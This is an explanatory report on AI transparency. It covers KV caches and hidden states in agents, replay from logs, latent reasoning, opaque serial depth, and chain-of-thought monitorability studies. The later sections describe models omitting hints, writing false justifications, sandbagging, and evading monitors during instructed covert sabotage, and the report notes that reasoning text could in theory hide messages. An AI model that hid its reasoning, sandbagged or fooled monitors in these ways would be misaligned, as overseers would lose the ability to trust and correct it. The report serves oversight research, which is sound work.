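# Access to hidden states and KV caches in deployed language-model agents, and what it means for transparency

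## What hidden states and KV caches are, and who can reach them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), computes with large arrays of numbers, and outputs one more token. An agent is software that calls such a model repeatedly, runs the commands the model writes, and feeds the results back in. People who review an agent's work usually read the text of its instructions, reasoning, messages and tool calls. Most of the numbers never reach them. Some are discarded as soon as the model moves on to the next token, and others stay in a server's memory for minutes or hours. Whoever runs the model can copy these numbers, change them or pass them to another model, and this may not be visible in the text. What this access makes possible depends on what the numbers are and whose machine holds them.

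### From one token to the next

Most current language models descend from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Qwen3-8B is a convenient example because it is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, Qwen, has published the weights. These are the roughly eight billion numbers that training produced and that stay fixed afterwards. The model's configuration file lists a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 36 layers.

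In Qwen3-8B, an embedding table turns each input token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which then passes through 36 layers in sequence. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small neural network then transforms each vector separately. Both operations add their results to the incoming vector, so a vector that starts out representing a word alone gradually comes to reflect the word's context. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods by which agents exchange internal numbers, defines a hidden state as the output of one complete layer for one token. A 1,000-token prompt therefore produces 36,000 hidden states. Many researchers call these "activations", but Liu uses that word more broadly, for any intermediate result inside a layer.

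To predict the next token, the model directly uses only the last token's vector at the top layer. It multiplies this vector by a large matrix to get one score for each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities that add up to 1. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process. Everything the model writes is emitted text, including tool calls and the reasoning text (also called "chain of thought") that it writes before an answer, whether or not a customer sees it.

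Sampling a token discards a lot of information. A single token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, by Liu's estimate, while the hidden state behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. That capacity is an upper limit, though, and nobody has measured that much useful content in a hidden state. The hidden state is also determined by the weights and the preceding tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a person with the complete text is missing.

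### Attention, and why a server keeps keys and values

Inside a layer, attention starts by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices. The results are three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. If the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the formula that Vaswani and colleagues give is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

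where $d_k$ is the length of a key. For one token it works like this. Take the token's query and compare it with every key by a dot product (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up). Divide each result by $\sqrt{d_k}$, turn the results into weights with softmax, and form the weighted average of the values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, likens this to a memory in which keys are addresses and values are contents. Suppose there are just two tokens, and their scaled scores are 2 and 0. Softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value with a little of the second's mixed in. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there because dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and large scores would push nearly all the weight onto one token early in training.

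Each layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads per layer, but each group of four shares one set of keys and values, so it has 8 key-value heads.

In text generation, a token may draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them zero weight. As a result, once a layer has computed a token's key and value, nothing that comes afterwards changes them. Hugging Face's *Caching*, a page in the documentation of a widely used library for running open models, justifies the key-value (KV) cache on this basis. To predict the 1,001st token, a model needs the keys and values of all 1,000 tokens before it. It had already computed 999 of those pairs by the previous step, so the server keeps them for reuse. The server has no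 reason to keep old queries, because each query is used only to compute its own token's output.

A model that starts from a single token and writes 1,000 more computes keys and values for 1,000 token positions in every layer if it uses a cache, and for 500,500 if it doesn't.

Serving software therefore works in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it produces one token at a time, and each token adds an entry to the cache. Liu points out that during decode the program has the hidden state of only the newest token, but a cache that covers every token so far. Together, the hidden states and the cache make up the model's internal state. Anyone who wants the hidden states from a run has to capture them as the model computes them. The cache stays in memory, so a person with access to the server's memory can copy it at any time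 while it exists.

### How large a cache gets

For a standard transformer, the size per token is the product of five numbers: 2 (one key and one value), the layers, the key-value heads per layer, the length of each key or value, and the bytes per number. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers and 8 key-value heads for Qwen3-8B, and Qwen's configuration file agrees and adds a head length of 128 and a 2-byte number format. That gives

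$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes per token.}$$

An agent run of 100,000 tokens is long but not unusual. Qwen3-8B needs a context extension to reach that length because its configuration file sets a limit of 40,960 positions, although its technical report lists 128K. At 100,000 tokens, the sizes are as follows.

| What someone keeps | Per token | Run of 100,000 tokens |
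|---|---|---|
| English text, at about 4 characters a token | about 4 bytes | about 0.4 MB |
| KV cache | 147,456 bytes | 14.7 GB |
| Hidden states of all 36 layers | 294,912 bytes | 29.5 GB |

The cache is about 37,000 times the size of the text. It would be four times as large if every query head had its own keys and values.

These figures are for one model, and they depend as much on a model's design as on its parameter count. Qwen3-30B-A3B has nearly four times the parameters of Qwen3-8B, but it has 48 layers with 4 key-value heads each, so it stores 192 keys per token, compared with 288 for Qwen3-8B. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of 64 layers use full attention, according to *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026). The other 48 combine information from past tokens into a running state of fixed size instead of storing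 a separate entry for each token. Capturing the complete internal state of such a model would require saving that running state as well as the cache.

### Reading, storing, altering and integrating

"Access to internal state" covers four quite different acts, and a person may be able to do one of them without the others.

Reading means copying the numbers out without changing the computation, so the agent behaves exactly as it would have unobserved. In Hugging Face's library, the configuration for Qwen3 models has a setting, `output_hidden_states`, that makes the model return its hidden states along with its usual output. It is off by default. The hidden states are 4,096 unlabelled numbers per token and layer, so interpreting them requires another tool, such as a probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states to detect one property.

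Storing means keeping the numbers after the step that produced them. Servers already do this with the KV cache, for speed, and delete it when the time saved no longer justifies the memory it uses. Keeping it so that somebody can examine it a month later is a different task, and the table gives an idea of the resources required.

Altering means changing the numbers or changing which of them later tokens can use. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of updating a cache after a fact in it has gone out of date. Masking sets the attention scores of chosen positions to minus infinity, which hides them but leaves the stored numbers in place. Rebuilding recomputes everything after the hidden passage. Compaction deletes the hidden entries and renumbers the positions of the rest. In one task, the history gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changes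 it to 18 and says to use the earlier unit. With the whole first record masked, six of eight models gave fewer complete answers: some left out the unit or got it wrong, and others answered correctly but then failed to stop. With only the number 12 masked, all eight models answered all 60 questions completely. The written history was the same in both conditions, so a reviewer with only the transcript could not tell why "hours" had dropped out of an answer. Altering a cache can also steer a model, as *Memory Inception* (2026) does with two open models. Its method can target individual attention heads or groups of heads that share keys and values.

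Integrating means feeding one model's internal state into another model's computation. The simplest case is two agents running on the same model. In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) describe a handoff in which the sender passes on its cache from every layer, and the receiver continues as if it had computed those keys and values itself. This cache relay can replace or accompany a written message. The internal states of different models are not directly compatible, so someone has to train or construct a translation between them. Liu found eighteen representative works on such exchanges up to mid-July 2026. Liu notes that passing hidden states from one model to another requires white-box access to both, meaning access to weights or hidden states, whereas black-box access allows only queries and outputs.

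Ordinary cache reuse resembles a relay, but a server reloads a saved cache only when a new request begins with the same text, so the model gets no information that the text did not already contain. In a relay, the receiving agent may act on information that does not appear in any message it was sent.

### What an agent adds to a single call

A chatbot that answers one question needs a cache for a few seconds, but an agent needs one for longer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends the model a new request on every turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, each request contains core instructions and tool definitions, followed by standing notes about the project and then the conversation so far, including all tool results. To call a tool, the model writes a command in an agreed format, the agent's software runs it, and the output comes back as more tokens. The tool receives only the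 text the model wrote, not its internal state.

An agent's request grows with each turn while its beginning stays the same, which is ideal for reusing a cache. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching describes an agent with long shared instructions and frequent tool calls, and reports that more than 90% of the input tokens in an example deployment came from the cache. If this illustrative figure is close to typical, most of the internal state behind an agent's latest action dates from earlier turns. A change to the stored cache early in a session would then affect every later turn that reused it, and the transcript would not show the change.

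Long sessions also run out of space in the context window. Agents then replace the older conversation with a shorter version, which is a second meaning of "compaction". This changes the text at the front of the request, so the old cache no longer matches from the first changed token onward, and the model computes new internal state from the shortened history.

Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own instructions and conversation, and therefore its own cache. The agents usually write to each other in natural language, and Liu remarks that these messages also serve as an audit log. The log is a useful side effect for reviewers, but it exists only while the agents communicate in text.

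### Who holds the internal state

Three parties are involved. The provider runs the model. The deployer builds and operates an agent that uses the model. An outside auditor belongs to neither and examines the agent or the model using whatever access the other two allow.

With a self-hosted model, the provider and the deployer are the same organisation. Hugging Face publishes a short Python program in which the cache is a variable. The program creates the cache and passes it to the model at each step, and whoever writes the program could also have it save the cache to disk or edit it. But many self-hosters run a ready-made server such as vLLM or SGLang, for which Qwen supplies the commands. The agent sends requests to that server through an interface in OpenAI's format, which returns text. So a company may own the machine that holds the internal state and still have only text in its logs,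 unless it takes extra steps to capture more.

When an agent reaches its model through a provider's interface, the internal state stays with the provider. OpenAI's prompt cache stores key and value tensors (arrays of numbers), not the tokens themselves, on the individual GPU machines serving the model. Under its data policy, OpenAI may keep these tensors encrypted for up to 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cache entry lasts five minutes by default, or one hour at a higher price, and each reuse restarts that period. Anthropic says it deletes entries promptly after they expire. The cache is always on for agents that run on Anthropic's managed service.

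The deployer sees very little of the hidden states or KV caches. OpenAI tells customers how many input tokens were read from the cache and how many were written to it, because those counts set the price. Customers cannot clear the cache manually. The counts do leak a little information, and OpenAI warns of "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits guesses at another user's prompt and watches for a hit. This reveals whether a text was processed before, but not what the model computed from it. Some interfaces also return encrypted items, which the deployer's software can send back but cannot read.

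The provider is not always the company that trained the model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and sets its own caching rules there. It typically clears caches within 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity and always within an hour of the last use, though an extended option keeps them for up to 24 hours. An investigator who wanted the cache of an agent on Azure would have to ask Microsoft.

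An outside auditor has less access. For an open-weight model, it can download the weights and examine hidden states on its own hardware. This shows how the model works in general, but to study a particular run the auditor still needs the deployer's records. For a closed model, it can send queries and read the deployer's logs, but anything deeper requires the provider's consent. Under the published retention rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Azure, an auditor who arrives a week after an incident will find that the prompt cache from the run is gone. Unless the provider made a separate copy, that internal state has to be recomputed from the weights and the text.

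## What a complete text record determines, and what it leaves out

An investigator with the model's weights and a complete text record may still be able to rebuild the KV cache after it has expired. In a standard transformer, the weights and the exact sequence of tokens processed determine the internal state of a finished run. Some newer ways of running models weaken this link between the text and the internal state, and one of them, latent reasoning, removes the written reasoning steps altogether.

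### Replaying a run

Write $x_1,\dots,x_t$ for the tokens up to position $t$ and $\theta$ for the weights. The hidden state at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\theta^{(\ell)}(x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

with no random term. Chance enters only when the program draws the next token, and the record shows how every draw came out. Anyone with the weights can feed the whole record in as if it were one long prompt, and a single prefill computes all the hidden states, keys and values again. For the 100,000-token run on Qwen3-8B, 0.4 MB of text and about 16 GB of weights regenerate some 44 GB of internal state. The new numbers may differ slightly from the originals, because computers round, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add. But the record fixes the tokens, so a small difference can't send the replay off into a different text.

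Tests in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) support this. Keys and values recomputed from the residual stream, the vector that passes up through the layers, matched the originals bit for bit. With the cache removed and everything recomputed from scratch, every model tested produced the same tokens under greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token.

For someone who has the full record, the internal state adds intermediate results but no new facts about the input. A model asked what year *Frankenstein*'s author was born may write only "1797". To get there, it probably had to represent Mary Shelley somewhere, though her name is in neither the question nor the answer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) cites earlier work that recovered such unstated intermediate results from hidden states. The text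 and weights determine these results, but someone still has to do the calculation and find them among thousands of unlabelled numbers.

Replay requires both the weights and the record. For a closed model, only the provider can have both unless it shares the weights.

### Capacity is not content

Liu's rough comparison of a token with a hidden state can be made exact for Qwen3-8B. A token carries at most $\log_2 151{,}936 \approx 17.2$ bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has a raw capacity of 65,536 bits, about 3,800 times as much. This ratio compares capacities, so it doesn't show that the text captures less than a thousandth of what the model has worked out.

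A hidden state can hold much less information than the memory it occupies. If the input is a single token, there are only 151,936 possible inputs, so the hidden state at a given layer can take at most 151,936 different values. It therefore holds at most 17.2 bits of information, although it takes up 65,536 bits of memory. After $t$ tokens the limit is $17.2t$ bits, which doesn't reach the raw capacity until about 3,800 tokens. Real text is much more predictable than random tokens, so the actual amount of information is lower than this limit. Some of the stored digits are also rounding noise, and later layers may ignore others.

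Raw capacity is more relevant to how much information one step of computation can pass to the next. A model that feeds a whole vector back into itself can pass much more between steps than one that feeds back a token.

### From hidden states back to the prompt

The text determines the hidden states, and the hidden states almost always determine the text. The second claim is less obvious because several parts of a transformer can map different vectors to the same result. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts nonetheless produce different last-token vectors with probability one.

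Their proof starts with two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the weights:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2.$$

If every component of the model is real-analytic (smooth enough to equal its own Taylor series around each point), then so is $g$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. They then show that gradient descent can't move the weights into the set where $g$ is zero.

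The result holds for a decoder-only transformer with real-analytic components, a finite vocabulary and context length, and random initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density, trained for a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It can fail if someone sets the weights by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values, and there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach 3,808 tokens, so on a real machine some long prompts must share a last-token vector. Nobody is likely to come across such a pair. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two final-layer vectors were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for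 a collision was one millionth. The theorem doesn't cover rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits, but this also produced no collisions in the models they tried.

The paper also introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state, then fixes that token and moves on to the second. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The last token's hidden state is enough in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient way to recover the prompt from it alone to future work.

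*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds the qualification that transformers are invertible only over restricted inputs, not in the strict mathematical sense. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem has such a restriction, since it covers prompts made of tokens but not input vectors that no token sequence would produce.

Storing hidden states therefore also means storing users' text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to both, so a provider that kept internal state for auditors would take on privacy obligations as well as storage costs.

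### When the log is not enough for replay

Replay needs every input to the computation, and a log may lack some of them, often part of the context. The deployer's log may leave out standing instructions, a retrieved document, or reasoning text that the provider returned only as an encrypted item. A replay from that log would not reproduce the original run's state, even with the model's weights.

An agent's software can also delete a passage while the server keeps the keys and values computed from it. The passage then still affects later tokens, so replaying the shortened conversation gives different hidden states. To reproduce the run, an investigator would need the deleted text and the time of each deletion.

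Servers short of memory may compress a cache by rounding its numbers or evicting some of its entries. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* compares five eviction methods, whose output matched the full-cache output on only 5% to 28% of tokens. These figures don't mean that most of the answers were wrong, because one changed token can alter everything after it. But a replay with a full cache can reconstruct a different computation from the one that took place, so the log would have to record the compression method and its settings.

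In a cache relay, the receiving agent's log lacks whatever the sender processed, and even both agents' logs may not be enough to determine the answer. In *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning*, Baquero and Brito (2026) split short word problems between two agents and had a third agent answer using the first two agents' joined caches. The usual way of joining caches puts one first and re-encodes the positions in the other. Swapping the order changed accuracy by 6 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 19 on Llama-3.1-8B, so an investigator also needs to know which cache came first. Baquero and Brito's method sorts the caches by a property of their contents, so it produces the same merged cache in either order.

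Latent reasoning is different from all of these because the missing text never existed.

### Latent reasoning, step by step

Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") in 2024. A standard model draws a token and uses that token's embedding as its next input. Coconut uses the top-layer hidden state instead, which is possible because the hidden state and the embedding have the same length.

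In detail, the model reads the question as ordinary tokens, and then a marker opens latent mode at position $i$. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$ and $h$ is a top-layer hidden state, the inputs up to a later position $t$ are

$$e(x_1),\dots,e(x_i),\,h_i,\,h_{i+1},\dots,h_{t-1}.$$

In latent mode, each hidden state becomes the next input. After a set number of steps, a second marker ends this mode and the model goes back to writing tokens. A reader of the log sees only the question, the answer, and perhaps the two markers between them.

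These latent steps involve no random draw, so a person with the weights, the question and the number of steps could still recompute them, though less reliably than ordinary text generation. In a replay of ordinary text generation, each recorded token supplies the exact input for the next step. In latent mode, rounding differences carry over from one step to the next, and there is no written step to check against.

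Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 for this in stages. The model first learned from written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with latent steps, then the first two, and so on, scoring the model only on the remaining text. The table compares the result with other ways of training the same model. GSM8k contains grade-school maths problems, and ProsQA contains logic puzzles that require searching a network of statements.

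| Training method | GSM8k accuracy | ProsQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, no latent steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Coconut's gain on ProsQA came mainly from the gradual removal of written steps during training, since a model that went through the same training stages without any latent steps (third row) did almost as well. On GSM8k the latent steps helped, though written reasoning was still better.

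The latent steps were partly readable. When Hao and colleagues converted the first one into token scores, the top tokens often corresponded to intermediate values in the calculation.

Published experiments have remained small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut on three models, the largest of which has four billion parameters.

### Does long reasoning have to be written down?

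Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a standard transformer must pass through written tokens. Latent reasoning worries people who monitor agents because it removes this limit.

Their argument depends on which way information can move. At layer 20, a new token reads keys and values from layer 20 of earlier tokens, which were computed from the output of layer 19. Information can therefore move to later tokens and higher layers, but it can return to lower layers only if the model outputs a token and reads it back as input. Without that step, the longest chain of computation in Qwen3-8B is 36 layers, however many tokens the cache holds.

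Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step depends on the one before, and each uses a full layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so it can do 36 steps in a pass. It therefore needs three passes and must write intermediate results at least twice before it can answer.

"Layer" is too loose a unit for comparing different designs. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count basic operations instead. They break a model's computation into operations on at most two numbers each and define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of them between one interpretable point and the next. Only sequence matters, so adding 4,096 numbers counts as 12 operations, because pairs can be added in parallel. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard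 transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a context of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr).$$

For Qwen3-8B at 40,960 tokens, this depth is $36 \times (48 + 16 + 17) = 2{,}916$. Doubling the context adds only 36. Latent reasoning multiplies the depth by the number of latent steps, so 100 steps would raise it to about 290,000. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open-weight model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000.

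The same reasoning applies to groups of agents. Exchanging text adds nothing to the depth, because each message is an interpretable point, but if agents exchange caches or hidden states, the depth grows with the longest chain of exchanges. If a model can read, process and rewrite a store of hidden states across sessions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound on the depth in terms of layers, vector length and number of tokens.

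The structural part of the argument is sound for standard transformers, but it applies only to the length of a chain of reasoning, and a model can still do a great deal in parallel. Hao and colleagues cite experiments in which models wrote only filler, such as dots, and still did better on problems that split into parallel parts. The tokens in the log of such a run contain none of the model's reasoning.

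A model may not need tokens for short chains of reasoning. GPT-2 learned to solve ProsQA puzzles, which take at most six steps, without writing the steps out. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning but leave open whether the most serious harms need much.

Reasoning that passes through tokens may also be unreadable. Korbak and colleagues expect people to understand it by default, because models learn to use words from human writing. That expectation is based on current training, and experiments are needed to show how much people can learn from reasoning text in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in theory hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that fine-tuning could eventually teach a model to do this.

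Depth figures depend on a similar judgement. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google model that refines many tokens at once over repeated steps. The model's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the bottleneck in its computation counts as uninterpretable, and 1.1 times if it counts as interpretable.

### What providers are known to run

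No provider was publicly known by early October 2026 to have deployed latent reasoning of Coconut's kind. The nearest reported case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a model runs its input through the same layers several times. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), the report described this use as limited and expected the reasoning text to stay legible. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI researchers accused the publication of causing undue alarm. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*

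Looping and latent reasoning are easy to confuse. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers adds computation before the next token but doesn't by itself suppress the reasoning text. If Astra loops this way and still writes a token at the end of each pass, OpenAI can replay a run from the tokens, the weights and the number of loops. The model does more unwritten computation between tokens, and it may need fewer written steps.

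Pachocki's figure is compatible with a real increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They also note that Astra's reasoning text is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, for reasons that are unclear. Most of them work at Redwood Research, whose chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, publicly criticised the reported design, so they are not neutral in the dispute.

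Neither a deployer nor an outside auditor can answer the question from Astra's logs. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish each model's depth, preferably as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Developers can calculate this from the architecture, training recipe and deployment settings before training begins, and publish it without releasing the weights.

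## Experiments on how much the emitted reasoning reveals

Even if a model has to write out any long chain of reasoning, the text may not mention what decided the answer. Researchers mostly test this by planting a clue in a question and checking whether the reasoning text acknowledges it, or by having a second model read the text and work out what the first one did. Both methods need the full reasoning text, which a provider always has but a deployer or outside auditor may not.

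### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model switches to C, the researcher concludes that the hint changed the answer and checks whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

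The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), an Anthropic study that tested whether models acknowledge using hints placed in their prompts. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that made them rely on hints more, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false justifications instead, according to a Brazilian press report, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). These are early results, and the developers have since replaced both models.

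Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Five kinds of hint added text to the question, and in 10,276 runs the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young scored the reasoning in two ways. A language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program counted any text containing certain key phrases as acknowledging the hint, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

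| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by single judge | Acknowledged, by key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
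| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ by 43 points on the expert hint, probably because they count different things. A model might write "the professor says C, but let me check" and then present its own argument for C. The key-phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judging was more lenient, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. So the famous 25% describes one model under one set of hints, not how much reasoning text leaves out in general. The criterion itself is also open to dispute. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found hints that shaped the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half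 of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer, using a rougher keyword count. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A deployer who sees only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

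Similar problems appear without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary benchmark questions and looked for contradictions, such as a model arguing for "yes" to both a question and its logical opposite. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

### Can a monitor tell what the agent did?

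A reviewer who wants to know whether an agent cheated doesn't need a complete account of its reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any reader who knows that fact can still follow the text. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, meaning how well a monitor (usually another language model) can predict some property of an agent's behaviour. Monitorability can be low because the text omits the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it.

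OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. Some change the agent's input, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires particular theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify the approach the model took. The rest concern a property that OpenAI can establish independently, such as whether an agent made a coding test pass without solving the task.

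The basic version of the main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning text did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation. OpenAI also followed two of its large reinforcement-learning runs, which train a model using rewards, and found no material decline in monitorability, though two runs are a small sample. The clearest exception was Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about pleasing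 the user is detectable; monitorability was very low on that test.

OpenAI also tried asking the agent afterwards whether it had used the hint or done something "sketchy". This helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning was short. It helped more when the monitor could read the agent's new reasoning as well as its reply, which suggests that the replies disclosed less than the reasoning did.

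Measuring the effect of a hint is harder than a single switched answer makes it look, because a model may give different answers to the same question by chance. Guan and colleagues run each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and estimate the effect as

$$\widehat{TE}=\hat p_1-\hat p_0,$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the shares of runs with the target behaviour, with and without the change. If a model gives the hinted answer in 18 of 30 hinted runs and in 3 of 30 others, the effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

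OpenAI's original method kept every question with a measured effect above zero. If a hint does nothing, about half the questions will still show a positive effect by chance. The monitor then has to find evidence of an influence that doesn't exist, which lowers the score. One test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) showed such a drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues now choose the questions using 60% of the runs and calculate the score from the rest. With this correction, too few questions remained late in training to report a score, so the apparent decline was noise.

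OpenAI has released most of the datasets, so others can run part of the suite on open models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* did this and found similar monitorability for DiffusionGemma and the corresponding Gemma model, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning text.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI was still optimistic earlier in 2026. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that a model with little control over its reasoning text would have trouble disguising it. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning text was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what it wrote.

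OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of how well models can control their reasoning text. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an instruction about that text, such as using only lowercase letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Astra's higher rate is an indirect warning sign, since following a formatting instruction is different from hiding a plan.

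The monitorability suite tests this more directly. Averaged over its evaluations, monitors did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most text lengths, both when they read only the reasoning and when they read everything. Most of the decline in the reasoning-only results came from Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, the gap largely closed in three environments but remained in two others. One of those two presents a health question with the patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave other reasons for them in its reasoning.

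Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of the difference was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers cited the hint more often. But OpenAI traced some of it to monitors misreading Sol's runs, and some to Astra concealing violations less well. Monitors with access to the reasoning text still did substantially better than those that saw actions alone.

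The result was different when OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage covertly. Monitors with access to Astra's actions then did significantly better than monitors reading only its reasoning. A specialised monitor set to flag anything suspicious missed almost nothing when it had the full record. OpenAI's production monitor was less reliable at assigning cases its highest priority, and Astra could also sandbag undetected when told to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing that reasoning down.

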